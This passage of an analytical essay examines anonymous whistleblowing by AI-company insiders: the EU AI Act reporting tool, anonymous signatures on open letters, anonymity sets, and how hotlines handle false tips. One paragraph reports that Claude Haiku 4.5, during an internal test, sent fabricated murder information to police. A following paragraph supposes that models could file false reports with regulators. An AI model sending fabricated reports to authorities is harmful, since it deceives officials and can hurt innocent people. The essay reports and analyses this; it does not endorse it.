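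The main official channel in Europe opened at the end of November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports that it is for people professionally connected to AI providers, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can report anonymously in any official EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can also attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. An anonymous report does not prove that its writer has a professional connection to an AI provider, so officials would have to check using the documents or the answers. The Commission does not appear to have published how they do this. Publishing the exact questions would help impostors, but a general description would let insiders judge the risk before they report.

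### Anonymous signatures on open letters

Open letters have let AI company employees speak publicly without giving readers their names. The organisers can learn who a signer is and then publish only the signer's employer.

In June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies not to retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The Hill counted 13 signers, six of them anonymous. With so few signers, the named ones may simply have known the anonymous ones, but that is a guess about how their identities were checked.

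Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signers said confidentiality agreements were the reason. Proving that all 13 had worked at AI companies would not have answered the objection, because readers cannot check a general accusation even when it comes from a real insider.

*We Will Not Be Divided*, the February 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI staff against military uses of AI, had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026), about twice the number in Engadget's early report. The organisers said they had no connection with any AI company or political group. Engadget reported that all the signers were verified as current employees, but Axios attributed that claim to the letter itself. Readers can't tell from the word "verified" what the organisers looked at, whether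 they kept it, or how many false signatures they rejected.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison later quoted a total of 1,324.

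The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved contains entries such as "Anonymous — Google", but doesn't explain how the organisers checked them. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name and the organisers had preferred to list his pseudonym, which shows that they held information they did not publish. His account doesn't show whether they also collected the names of the anonymous signers. If they did, a record linking those names to the entries would be the most dangerous file they had.

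A false signature is much easier to discover when it carries a name, because the real person can complain. Nobody can disown "Anonymous — Google", so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the anonymous entries are genuine. This doubt hardly affects the letter's message, because even if all 267 anonymous signatures on the first-day list were false, 867 named ones would remain. A hoaxer also had little to gain from adding a name to a statement that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed, so the letter was not much of a test of the organisers' checks.

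The signers' anonymity sets were large. thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn to estimate that Anthropic had 5,567 employees, of whom 546 (9.8%) had signed. Even if all 546 had signed by name, an anonymous signer from Anthropic would have been hidden among the other 5,021 employees. The estimated shares of employees who had signed were 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Any employee might hold the opinion expressed in a letter, but a letter revealing the result of a secret test would shrink the anonymity set to the few people who had seen the result.

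The model could still help with a leaked document that many people have read, though not with a memo that only five people received. If a company sent a memo to 2,000 employees, organisers could verify the employment of 20 who were willing to confirm that the published text was accurate, then release only the number. That would make it harder for the company to falsely deny the memo, without adding details about any of the 20.

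### False tips

*Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected anonymous cases involving AI insiders that AIWI tracked between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. AIWI found that this was more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. Because AIWI selected the cases, the figures do not measure how many insiders came forward. The cases could also include an undetected impostor.

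There appear to be no public figures on how many AI-written tips reach hotlines or regulators. The clearest example is a police tip rather than a leak about an AI developer. During an internal test at Anthropic, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police fabricated information about an unsolved murder, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026). The message was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. Police criticised Anthropic's safeguards and its delay in disclosing the incident.

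No hoaxer appears to have been behind that report. Investigators often ask who would benefit from a false accusation, and in this case nobody would have. A model that can fill in web forms could send a regulator a false report about an AI company in the same way, even if nobody had a grudge against the company. One blocked message doesn't show how often this happens or how well spam filters work. A filter that stops a false tip may also stop a true one, and the people running it would seldom find out.

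Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 20 are genuine, and needs six hours to investigate each. Investigating all of them would take 6,000 hours. A filter that passes 90% of the genuine reports and 10% of the false ones would leave 116 reports and about 700 hours of work, but it would discard two genuine reports every month. A filter that looks for AI-written text could do worse, because it would be most likely to reject insiders who had followed AIWI's advice and used a language model to hide their writing style.

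Requiring a name would discourage many false reports. The European Commission already requires identification and contact details for ordinary complaints under the AI Act, and allows anonymity only in a separate tool for people with a professional connection to a provider. An employee who could lose their job may not report without that anonymity, so officials have to accept a greater risk of false reports through this tool. They can spend less time on false reports by asking one or two questions through the inbox before investigating. An automated sender may never return to answer, though a more capable AI agent could, and a frightened employee might not log in again for weeks.
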